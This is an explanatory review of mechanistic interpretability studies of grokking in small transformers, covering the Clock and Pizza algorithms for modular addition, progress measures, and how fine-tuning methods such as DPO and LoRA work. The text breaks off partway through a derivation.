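# How neural networks grok and how fine-tuning changes them: findings of mechanistic studies

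## Grokking, fine-tuning and how researchers look inside networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. A training procedure feeds it examples, measures its errors with a single number called the loss, and adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss. A network generalizes when it also does well on examples it was not trained on. Usually this ability improves alongside performance on the training examples. Grokking is generalization that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, for example to turn a general text predictor into a chat assistant.

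Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Researchers need it to study grokking and fine-tuning because outputs alone often cannot show what training changed inside a network. A network whose test accuracy is still at chance may or may not be forming a general rule in its weights. When a fine-tuned model stops answering some kind of question, the knowledge may be gone or merely blocked. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that two models can give the same output for every input while running very different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut.

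### The original observation

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered and named the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small networks on tables of binary operations, rules that combine two symbols into a third. Most of the tables covered addition, subtraction, division and several polynomials modulo 97, where only the remainder after division by 97 counts. Others came from composing the 120 permutations of five objects, known as S₅. Each element was represented by an arbitrary symbol that gave no information about digits or ordering, so the network could learn how the elements relate only from the equations.

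An addition table modulo 97 has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. For each run, the researchers trained the network on a random subset of the entries and tested it on the rest. The task resembles a Sudoku, with blanks to fill in from the visible cells. A network that had only memorized the visible cells would have to guess the blanks and would get about one in 97 right.

A network of this size, with about 400,000 weights apart from its embeddings, can easily store the training equations. Power and colleagues checked this by replacing the answers to some of the equations with wrong ones shuffled from other equations. Every run still reached 100 percent accuracy on the training set, including the wrong answers, so perfect training accuracy doesn't show that a network has found the rule.

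Their best-known run trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely moved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. The test loss, which also penalizes confidence in wrong answers, rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell again. At step 10,000, the results looked like ordinary memorization.

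Power and colleagues used weight decay in most of their other experiments but left it out of this run to emphasize how late generalization can begin. The delay also depended heavily on the amount of data. For S₅, when the training set held around 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing one percent of the training data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50 percent. With much larger training sets, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together. For one polynomial, x³ + xy² + y, the networks never generalized within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95 percent of the table.

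Of the changes to training that the researchers tried, weight decay helped most: it more than halved the data needed compared with most of the alternatives. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, on top of the usual correction for errors. In AdamW, the optimizer that Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced, a weight θ changes as follows:

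new θ = θ − η × (error correction) − η × λ × θ

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. Power and colleagues mostly used η = 0.001 and λ = 1, so each step removed a thousandth of every weight. A weight that no longer helped lower the loss would shrink to about 37 percent of its size in 1,000 steps. For language models, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical λ. The last term is separate because Adam, the older optimizer, divides each weight's correction by a running measure of its recent gradients. If the size penalty were part of the loss, Adam would divide it too, and weights with large gradients would shrink less than the others.

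Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of some networks that had generalized. For modular addition, the numbers lay along a ring in an order that matched the arithmetic, although the input did not encode any order. The structure was clearer in networks trained with weight decay.

### A one-layer transformer, step by step

The networks in these experiments were transformers, the design behind today's language models. The parts are easiest to follow in a transformer with a single layer, such as the one Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. That network adds two numbers modulo 113. Its input is three tokens, "a b =", and it gives its answer at the last one.

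The embedding matrix holds one column of 128 numbers for each possible token. The network first looks up the column for each input token and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each position. Every later part of the network reads from this total and adds its own output to it.

Attention then moves information between positions. It is the only part of the network that brings information from a and b to the same position. This network has four parallel attention heads. Each head computes a "query" vector from the total at "=" and a "key" vector from the total at every position, and scores each position by how well its key matches the query. A softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The head also computes a "value"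 vector from the total at each position, takes the weighted average of these values, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream at "=".

Next is the multilayer perceptron (MLP). It multiplies the total at "=" by a matrix to get 512 values, called neurons. It then replaces every negative value with zero and multiplies by a second matrix to return to 128 numbers. Without the zeroing, the two matrices would be equivalent to one, and the MLP could only compute a linear map.

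Last, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the final total into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer. Another softmax converts the logits into probabilities. In one line:

logits = W_U × (embedding + attention output + MLP output), all taken at "="

Since W_U is linear, each of the three terms contributes separately to every logit, and researchers can calculate each contribution. Language models stack many such layers and include a normalization step that makes the split only approximate, but they have the same additive structure. Barez and colleagues count this structure among the main reasons why transformers are suited to this kind of analysis.

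### Clock arithmetic and the Fourier transform

*Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) explains modular addition with a clock face, on which five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. The numbers 0 to p − 1 form a group under addition modulo p, meaning that the operation is associative, 0 is the neutral element and every element has an inverse (adding p − a undoes adding a). The group is cyclic because repeatedly adding 1 produces every element.

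A task can have the structure of a cyclic group even if it isn't written as modular addition. Modulo 5, for example, the powers of 2 run through 2, 4, 3 and 1, so multiplying two nonzero numbers amounts to adding their exponents modulo 4. Power and colleagues point out that, for a network that sees only arbitrary symbols, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime p is the same problem as adding modulo p − 1.

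The clock picture also turns the arithmetic into geometry. Each number a is a point on a circle at the angle 2πa/p, with coordinates cos(2πa/p) and sin(2πa/p). Adding b rotates the point by 2πb/p, and because adding p is a full turn, the sum wraps around at p automatically. If the angle is 2πka/p instead, the numbers go around the circle k times, and k is called the frequency. If p is prime, every frequency from 1 to p − 1 still gives each number its own point, but the order of the numbers around the circle depends on k.

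The discrete Fourier transform finds such frequencies in data. For odd p, any list of p values f(0), …, f(p − 1) is the sum of a constant and of cosine and sine waves with frequencies from 1 to (p − 1)/2. The transform computes how much of each wave the list contains. For the cosine of frequency k the amount is

(2/p) × the sum over n of f(n) cos(2πkn/p)

For p = 5, the list 5, −0.43, 2.93, 2.93, −0.43 looks irregular, but the Fourier transform reduces it to a constant of 2 and a cosine of frequency 2 with height 3. The plainer-looking list 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 needs a constant of 0.2 and cosines of height 0.4 at both available frequencies. A list's appearance is therefore a poor guide to how many frequencies it contains. Each row of an embedding matrix for the numbers 0 to p − 1 is a list of this kind, with one value for every number. If a network represents numbers by their places on circles,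 the transform of those rows will be close to zero at all but a few frequencies.

### What fine-tuning does

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The result is the base model. In the simplest kind of fine-tuning, called supervised fine-tuning, they collect prompts with good answers and continue the same next-token training on those answers.

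Preference training instead uses comparisons, in which people see two answers to a prompt and choose the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the older pipeline. Developers first train a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. They fit it so that the probability of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty of strength β keeps the model's output probabilities near those of a reference model, normally the supervised model from which this stage began. The penalty applies only to outputs and does not directly limit how far the weights may move.

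Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets by without the reward model and without sampling answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best model under the penalized objective already determines the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when one compares two answers. The comparisons can therefore train the language model directly. For a prompt x with preferred answer y₁ and rejected answer y₂, the loss is

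−log σ( β log[π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] )

where π is the probability under the model in training and π_ref the probability under the reference model. At the start the two models are identical, both ratios equal 1, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers it only to about 0.626. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get more weight in the update. The loss depends on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall even while both answers become less likely, provided the rejected one loses more.

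Reinforcement learning does not require human preferences. For example, a program can check the model's answers to math problems, and training then reinforces the text that led to correct answers. Unlike a supervised example, which supplies every token to imitate, a reward only scores what the model wrote.

All of these methods can update every weight, or train far fewer parameters with low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains an addition to it, the product BA of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, the setting in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), B and A together have 65,536 entries, 1/256 of the nearly 16.8 million in W. At this rank, the addition can shift the matrix's output along at most eight directions. LoRA is convenient for studying fine-tuning because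 it keeps the whole change separate from the original weights, so researchers can measure it, scale it down or remove it.

### Tools for looking inside

The most direct method is to inspect the weights, for example by multiplying matrices to see what a chain of parts does to each input, or by taking the Fourier transform of an embedding. This works well in small networks with a known task. In large models, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so examining neurons one at a time is confusing.

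In ablation, researchers remove part of a network, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average, and measure how much performance drops. A large drop shows that the network relied on that part. No drop is harder to interpret, since another part may do the same job.

Activation patching copies internal activity from one run of a network into another. Suppose an addition network processes 3 + 4 and then 3 + 9. If copying one attention head's output from the second run into the first moves the answer from 7 toward 12, that head carries information about the second number. Researchers use ablation and patching to find circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts and connections that carry out an identifiable computation. A circuit is faithful to the degree that it reproduces what the whole network does.

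A probe is a simple classifier, often linear, that researchers train to read some property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from a network's internal activity. High accuracy shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues recommend treating probe results as hypotheses to test with interventions.

Sparse dictionaries address the problem of neurons with mixed meanings. The usual kind, a sparse autoencoder, learns a long list of directions and approximates each activity vector as a sum of a few of them. Its training balances accurate reconstruction against the amount of activity in the list. Each entry in the list is called a latent, and researchers interpret it by looking at the inputs that activate it most. A variant called the crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models at once.

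Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activity as it runs. A common choice is the average activity on prompts that produce some behavior minus the average on prompts that do not. If the behavior grows or fades with the amount added, the direction influences it. The added direction may work through pathways that the model does not normally use for that behavior, so a successful steering experiment does not show how the model produces the behavior without steering.

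## A one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113

The rings that Power and colleagues saw in their networks' output weights suggested that the networks had learned the structure of clock arithmetic, but did not show how a network gets from two points on a ring to a sum. Nanda and colleagues worked this out for a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, then used the answer to re-examine its training.

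There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113. The researchers trained the network on 30 percent of them, about 3,830 pairs, and tested it on the rest. They used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1 for 40,000 epochs. Each epoch, or pass through the training data, was a single step because every update used the whole training set. Training accuracy quickly reached 100 percent. Test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100 percent.

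### The Clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues named the algorithm they found Fourier multiplication, and later papers often call it the Clock. It uses a handful of frequencies. For each frequency k, let w = 2πk/p be the angle that corresponds to adding 1. The network then does the following:

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these values and combine the products into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

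   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

4. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these cosines over all the frequencies.

The embedding is a lookup table, so the network can store the 113 values it needs for each wave instead of calculating cosines. Scoring the answers is a linear step, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for a given c and a weight matrix can store them. Only the multiplication requires the nonlinear parts of the network.

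The cosine for an answer c reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of p, so the algorithm needs no separate step to take the remainder.

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, where the right answer is 8 − 7 = 1. At frequency 1, the angle w is 360/7 degrees, or about 51.4. The number 3 has cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434, and the number 5 has cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975. The identities give

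cos(w(a+b)) = (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.62

sin(w(a+b)) = (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) ≈ 0.78

These are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, which is where the number 1 sits on the circle. Scoring all seven answers at frequencies 1 and 2 gives:

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
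| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores about 0.38 higher than the next-highest answers, 0 and 2. With frequency 2 alone, the next-highest answers are 4 and 5, but their scores at frequency 1 are very low. Adding the scores from both frequencies increases the right answer's lead to about 1.60.

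Modulo 113, extra frequencies matter far more. On any single circle, the nearest wrong answer scores about 0.998, so the right one leads by only 0.0015. To widen that lead to ten points, the network would have to multiply the wave by about 6,500, and weight decay penalizes such large weights. Nanda and colleagues show how combining frequencies helps, since a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency can score low at another. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. The network they analyzed uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, these five put the right answer about 2.4 points ahead of the highest-scoring wrong answer, so multiplying the waves by a little over 4 gives a ten-point lead.

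### Evidence that the network computes this

The weights and activations contain many periodic patterns. A Fourier transform of the embedding is close to zero at all but six of the 56 possible frequencies. Later parts of the network make significant use of only five of these six, the ones just listed, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies. One attention head's weights vary with the inputs at frequency 35, and one neuron's activity varies at frequency 42. The input symbols are arbitrary, so these patterns are very unlikely to be accidental. But many algorithms could produce them, so they don't by themselves show that the network uses the Clock.

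The output weights give more specific evidence. Removing the direct path around the MLP leaves accuracy unchanged, so the researchers could treat the logits as the 512 neuron activations multiplied by a single matrix, the product of the MLP's output matrix and the unembedding. This matrix could use 113 independent combinations of neurons, but it uses ten, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Rebuilding the matrix from those ten directions alone gave an error under 0.55 percent of the matrix's overall size.

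The algorithm also predicts what each of the ten combinations should contain, namely cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)). For the cosine at frequency 14, the largest measured terms were

44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)

which is very nearly 44 times the identity for the cosine of a sum. Across the ten combinations, a single predicted term explained between 93.2 and 98.2 percent of the variance. The logits themselves, over all pairs and all answers, are about 1.44 million numbers. A sum of the five cosines cos(w(a+b−c)), with only five fitted coefficients, explained 95 percent of their variance.

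Most neurons in the MLP specialize in one frequency. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variance in the neuron's activation. The 44 neurons for frequency 14 affect the logits almost entirely through the sine and cosine of that frequency.

The attention heads do part of the multiplication. Each head splits its attention between a and b, and a's share is roughly 0.5 plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. In two of the heads, the values that the head moves are waves of the same frequency, so weighting the values multiplies one wave by another. The other two heads move almost identical values, and their weights add up to one, so the waves in their weights cancel and the pair passes on a stronger copy of the embedding. Nanda and colleagues guess that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that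 these heads compensate for it.

The ablations test whether the network depends on these structures. For comparison, a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability has a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their quadratic formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten combinations of neurons | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
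| Keep only the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) parts of the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten combinations of neurons | 5.27 |

Removing ten of the 512 directions makes the network do worse than a uniform guess, but removing nearly everything else lowers its loss. The improvements are tiny in absolute terms because the network already gets almost every answer right. If the explanation had missed something important, removing the rest would have raised the loss.

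Four more runs with different random starting weights each settled on three or four key frequencies, which differed from run to run. Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the amount of training data, and found some version of the algorithm in every network that was trained with weight decay and generalized. The sum of cosines sometimes fit the logits much less closely. For a network trained on 80 percent of the pairs, it explained only 63.9 percent of the logit variance. Other researchers have since disputed how widely the Clock interpretation holds.

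### Restricted and excluded loss

Once the researchers knew the final algorithm, they could look for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change fairly smoothly, starting before the sudden change in the network's behavior. To compute either measure, they first wrote the logits as a sum of waves in a and b.

Restricted loss is the loss measured after removing everything except the constant and the waves that make up cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at the key frequencies. It is low if the Clock circuit works, whatever else the network may be doing.

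Excluded loss instead measures the loss on the training data after removing only the key frequencies. Memorized answers should be spread over all frequencies, so removing five should barely raise the loss. If the network uses the Clock to produce its training answers, removing those five raises the loss sharply. A network with low training loss and high excluded loss is therefore computing its training answers and no longer recalling them.

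With these two curves, Nanda and colleagues divided the run into three phases:

| | Memorization | Circuit formation | Cleanup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epochs | 0 to 1,400 | 1,400 to 9,400 | 9,400 to 14,000 |
| Training loss | falls | stays low | stays low |
| Test loss | high | high | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
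| Sum of squared weights | rises | falls | falls sharply |

During memorization, the network fits the training pairs without the key frequencies. During circuit formation, training loss stays flat and test loss stays high, but the steady rise in excluded loss shows that the network is switching from recalling answers to computing them. The weights shrink over the same period, which suggests that weight decay drives the change. In a run without weight decay, excluded loss did not rise and the network did not generalize.

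Test loss stays high while the general circuit grows because the logits are the sum of the circuit's cosines and the output of the memorizing weights, which is noise on unseen pairs. When the researchers kept only the key frequencies, accuracy during training was higher than the whole network's, so the network could already generalize apart from that noise. Around epoch 9,400, the circuit is good enough to fit the training data without the memorized answers, and weight decay removes the weights that hold them. Test accuracy jumps during this cleanup.

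In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier write-up of the same project, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) used these curves to argue against the idea that training wanders at random among weight settings that fit the training data until it happens on one that generalizes. A random walk would not be expected to make systematic progress for thousands of epochs before finding such a setting. The embedding had visibly begun to concentrate on a few frequencies by epoch 7,000, about 2,000 epochs before test loss began to fall.

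Barez and colleagues point out that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. That is true here because the key frequencies differ from run to run and are known only at the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest partly avoiding this by computing excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately and taking the largest value, but this still requires knowing in advance that the network will use frequencies. They also acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

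Memorization and circuit formation may overlap more than the loss curves suggest. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) studied a simpler network without attention, in which a single layer of 256 neurons adds modulo 97. For each neuron, Swaroop kept only the frequency of the strongest wave in its weights and the positions of three waves, those over a, over b and over the answers. Swaroop then built a new network from ideal waves with those frequencies and positions. When 30 percent of the training labels were wrong, the trained networks got 0.40 percent of unseen pairs right, and the rebuilt ones got 95.8 percent. Rebuilding also recovered substantial accuracy from networks saved just as they reached 99 percent on the training set, long before they generalized.

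Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that the weights already largely encode during memorization. This is compatible with the excluded-loss curves, because weights can contain faint waves that the outputs do not yet depend on. But the rebuilding procedure also does a lot of cleanup, keeping only the strongest wave in each neuron and giving every neuron the same strength. Swaroop used a control with random weights to rule out the procedure itself as the source of the accuracy. Swaroop also studied a different network, whose input weights are close to square waves, while the transformer's are smooth. Nanda and Lieberum mention a hint that the transformer behaves similarly. Eric Michaud projected a network's embedding from the start of training onto the main axes of its final embedding and found something already roughly circular.

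### What the analysis leaves open

Nanda and colleagues write that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm, and the biggest gap in that account is the MLP. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that the 2023 analysis describes the waves that go into the MLP and the combinations that come out, but does not explain how zeroing negative values turns one into the other. (Lawrence Chan is an author of both papers.)

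Yip and colleagues then supplied an explanation for a related transformer that adds modulo 59 and whose attention is fixed, so that a and b always get equal weight. Averaging the points for a and b gives a point at half the summed angle, w(a+b)/2, apart from a factor that depends on a − b. The MLP has to double that angle. Each neuron shifts the wave by its own phase φ, sets the negative half to zero, and adds the result to the logit for c with a weight proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, the sum over neurons approximates an integral from −π to π:

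∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c))

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Removing the negative half of a wave this way creates, among other things, a component at twice the frequency. The output weights select that component, and the others cancel in the sum over neurons, whose phases are spread around the circle. In the main network that Yip and colleagues examined, the phase of each neuron's output weights was almost exactly twice the phase of its input, as the formula requires. The explanation does not directly apply to the network that adds modulo 113, because its attention weights vary and two of its heads do some of the multiplication before the MLP.

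Nanda and Lieberum list other open questions. They did not work out how the network memorizes, so the weights that cleanup removes remain unexplained. The embedding holds a sixth frequency, 31, that the rest of the network barely uses. They could not explain why training settles on these frequencies, or why it settles on five or six of them. When they continued the run, the network went through another small, abrupt change around epoch 43,000. They did not understand this change, and they analyzed the network as it was before it.

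In a later comment on that post, Nanda wrote that he is proud of the project but thinks people often overrate it. He values it mainly as a proof of concept that one can take a trained network apart and find a nontrivial algorithm nobody had expected. He considers the algorithm itself and the findings about grokking much less interesting. The techniques rely on Fourier structure peculiar to this task, and he thinks people underestimate how much harder it is to interpret even a one-layer language model.

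He also warns against treating grokking as a key to how language models learn, because it appears only when the training settings are just right. The experiments of Nanda and colleagues support this. Networks trained on 60 percent or more of the pairs generalized immediately, and those trained on 10 or 20 percent had not generalized after 40,000 epochs. When the modulus was 401, which makes the table much larger, networks trained on 30 percent of the pairs generalized without delay at all six weight decay settings they tried. Large language models train under very different conditions and are rarely trained on the same text twice. Nanda describes further work on small algorithmic networks as largely exhausted and has turned to language models, though he still hopes that the Fourier algorithm will prove relevant to how they add.

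## One algorithm for modular addition, or several?

Nanda and colleagues found some version of the Clock in every network that they trained with weight decay and that generalized. This fitted an idea called universality: networks trained on the same task learn to compute the answer in the same way, so explaining one also explains the others. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then described networks of nearly the same design that seemed to use a different algorithm. Two 2025 papers, by largely the same researchers as each other, argue that the difference is much smaller than it looks.

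### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Model B had ordinary attention, but in Model A they fixed the attention so that every position always got the same weight. The Clock algorithm requires multiplying a wave in a by a wave in b, which fixed attention cannot do. Model A still reached 100 percent accuracy, and its embedding also placed the numbers on circles.

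With equal weights, attention can only average the embeddings of a and b, as in the network of Yip and colleagues. At each frequency, the average is the midpoint between two points on a circle:

cos(w(a−b)/2) × ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) )

The midpoint lies on a line through the center whose direction depends only on a + b. The difference a − b determines the midpoint's distance from the center and which side it is on. Each possible sum therefore has its own pair of opposite slices of the disc, and the network has to determine which pair contains the midpoint.

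The MLP can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. Both are 1 at 0 degrees and 0 at 45 degrees, and at 22.5 degrees they are 0.54 and 0.71. Subtracting the absolute value of the midpoint's second coordinate from that of its first thus doubles the angle and gives about |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b)). The same operation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. Trained networks use more neurons and get a closer fit, in the way that Yip and colleagues later described with their integral. In one network that Zhong and colleagues took apart, 44 neurons served a single circle. The output weights then score each answer c as in the Clock, and the logit is

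|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c))

The Clock's logit is the same but without the first factor. This factor weakens the Pizza when a and b lie nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the center and every answer gets a logit near zero.

Several circles can make up for this, because numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another. For p = 7, the factor depends on the distance between a and b around the clock face:

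| Distance between a and b | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The sum 3 + 5 has distance 2, and 0 + 3 has distance 3. With frequency 1 alone, the right answer leads by only 0.08 for 0 + 3 and by 0.23 for 3 + 5. Adding frequency 2 raises the leads to 0.76 for 0 + 3 and 0.51 for 3 + 5. The Clock gave 3 + 5 a lead of 1.60 with the same two frequencies, so the Pizza has simpler arithmetic but smaller margins.

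Model A depended on this kind of correction. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of its embedding, it got 32.8 percent of the pairs right and failed completely at certain values of a − b. Each of its three main circles also had a companion at twice the frequency. The companion's factor is cos(w(a−b)), which is −1 for opposite pairs, so with its sign reversed the companion supports the right answer where the main circle gives almost no signal. Removing the companions lowered the finished network's accuracy by just 0.3 percentage points, but removing one early in the training of a similar network lowered accuracy by 1.8 points.

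### Measuring the difference

Zhong and colleagues defined two measures to sort networks automatically. One, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to a small change in the embedding of a and to the same change in the embedding of b. The Clock multiplies the two embeddings, so the effect of changing one depends on the other, and the responses generally differ. The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the responses match. The score was 99.37 percent for Model A and 33.36 percent for Model B. Model A's design nearly guarantees its high score, since fixed attention adds the two embeddings before they reach the MLP. The score therefore rules out the Clock for Model A but gives little information about what the MLP does with the sum.

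Distance irrelevance is more informative on that point. It is the variation in the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b, divided by the logit's variation over all pairs. A low value means that the logit depends largely on the distance between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

The researchers also fitted both formulas to Model A's logits, keeping one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance on each of the three circles, and the Clock formula about 75 percent. The Clock formula explains as much as it does because both formulas contain the wave cos(w(a+b−c)).

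Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention rate continuously from 0, where attention is fixed, to 1, where it is ordinary. At a width of 128, networks with low rates mostly learned the Pizza algorithm and those with high rates mostly learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp change in between. Wider networks needed a higher rate to learn the Clock. The researchers suggest this is because extra width gives the linear layers longer vectors, while each attention weight remains a single number. After several tries, they got a network of width 1,024 to learn the Pizza algorithm even with ordinary attention.

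These comparisons leave out most of the networks. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 percent of the deeper ones passed the test for circular embeddings. The others had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not explain.

### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clocks and Pizzas are two implementations of a single, more abstract procedure. They model this procedure on the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a problem modulo n into smaller ones when n is a product of factors that share no divisor greater than 1. For example, 91 is 7 × 13. The numbers that leave remainder 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and those that leave remainder 10 when divided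 by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Among the numbers from 0 to 90, only 10 is in both lists. Each list is a coset, which for modular addition means a set of evenly spaced numbers.

A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 cannot be split this way, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets. Modulo 66, for example, a wave of frequency 11 repeats exactly every six numbers. It has the same height at 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 60, and these numbers form a true coset. Modulo 67, six steps fall just short of a full cycle, so the height declines slowly, from 1 at 0 to 0.996 at 6, 0.98 at 12 and 0.96 at 18. A ReLU neuron tuned to this wave responds to these numbers with gradually decreasing strength. For each frequency, the network gives higher scores to numbers in the approximate coset around the right answer. Adding the scores across frequencies takes the place of intersecting the lists.

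The approach also gives an estimate of how many frequencies a network needs. A wrong answer is a problem only if it scores close to the maximum at nearly every frequency. With frequencies chosen at random, the chance of this shrinks exponentially as their number m grows. There are n − 1 wrong answers to rule out, so m has to grow like the logarithm of n. For the right answer to lead by more than δm with probability at least ρ, McCracken and colleagues derive the condition

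m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

With ρ = 1/2 and δ ≈ 0.156, this becomes m > ln n. For n = 113, ln n is about 4.7, and the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed uses five key frequencies. The derivation treats the top of each cosine as a parabola, so the inequality is better treated as a rule of thumb than a strict bound. In experiments with moduli from single digits to several thousand, the number of learned frequencies grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus in transformers with fixed attention, transformers with ordinary attention, and plain MLPs.

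McCracken and colleagues also replaced neurons with fitted waves. In the first layer, each replacement was a wave in a plus a wave in b, and accuracy stayed at 100 percent over a large share of the training settings they tried. They explain the strange embedding curves by noting that plotting a component of frequency 35 against one of frequency 8 produces a looping figure, even though each is a pure wave. This probably doesn't explain how many networks failed the circularity test of Zhong and colleagues, because that test scores each component separately and gives the top score to a pure wave of any frequency.

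The proposal's weakness is that it fits any neuron that computes a wave. A wave is positive over one unbroken stretch of its own circle, so such a neuron always responds to an approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their proof simple and that the harder task is showing that the neurons compute waves. The analogy with the theorem is also loose. A remainder modulo 7 cannot identify a number modulo 91, but when the modulus is prime, a single circle already puts every number at a different point. Additional frequencies only increase the correct answer's margin over the others.

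The evidence is mixed on whether networks favor exact cosets where the modulus has any, as one might expect if they were approximating the theorem. Networks trained modulo 66 learned frequencies that give exact cosets more often than others. But across 100,000 MLPs trained modulo 91, all frequencies appeared about equally often, as they did modulo the prime 89.

### The same disc in both networks

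In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, made a more specific claim: transformers with fixed and with ordinary attention feed the same geometric object into the MLP. They start from neurons whose input, before ReLU, has the form

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

and ask what shape all the neurons of one frequency trace out together as a and b vary. If φ = φ′ in every neuron, the expression expands to

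(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

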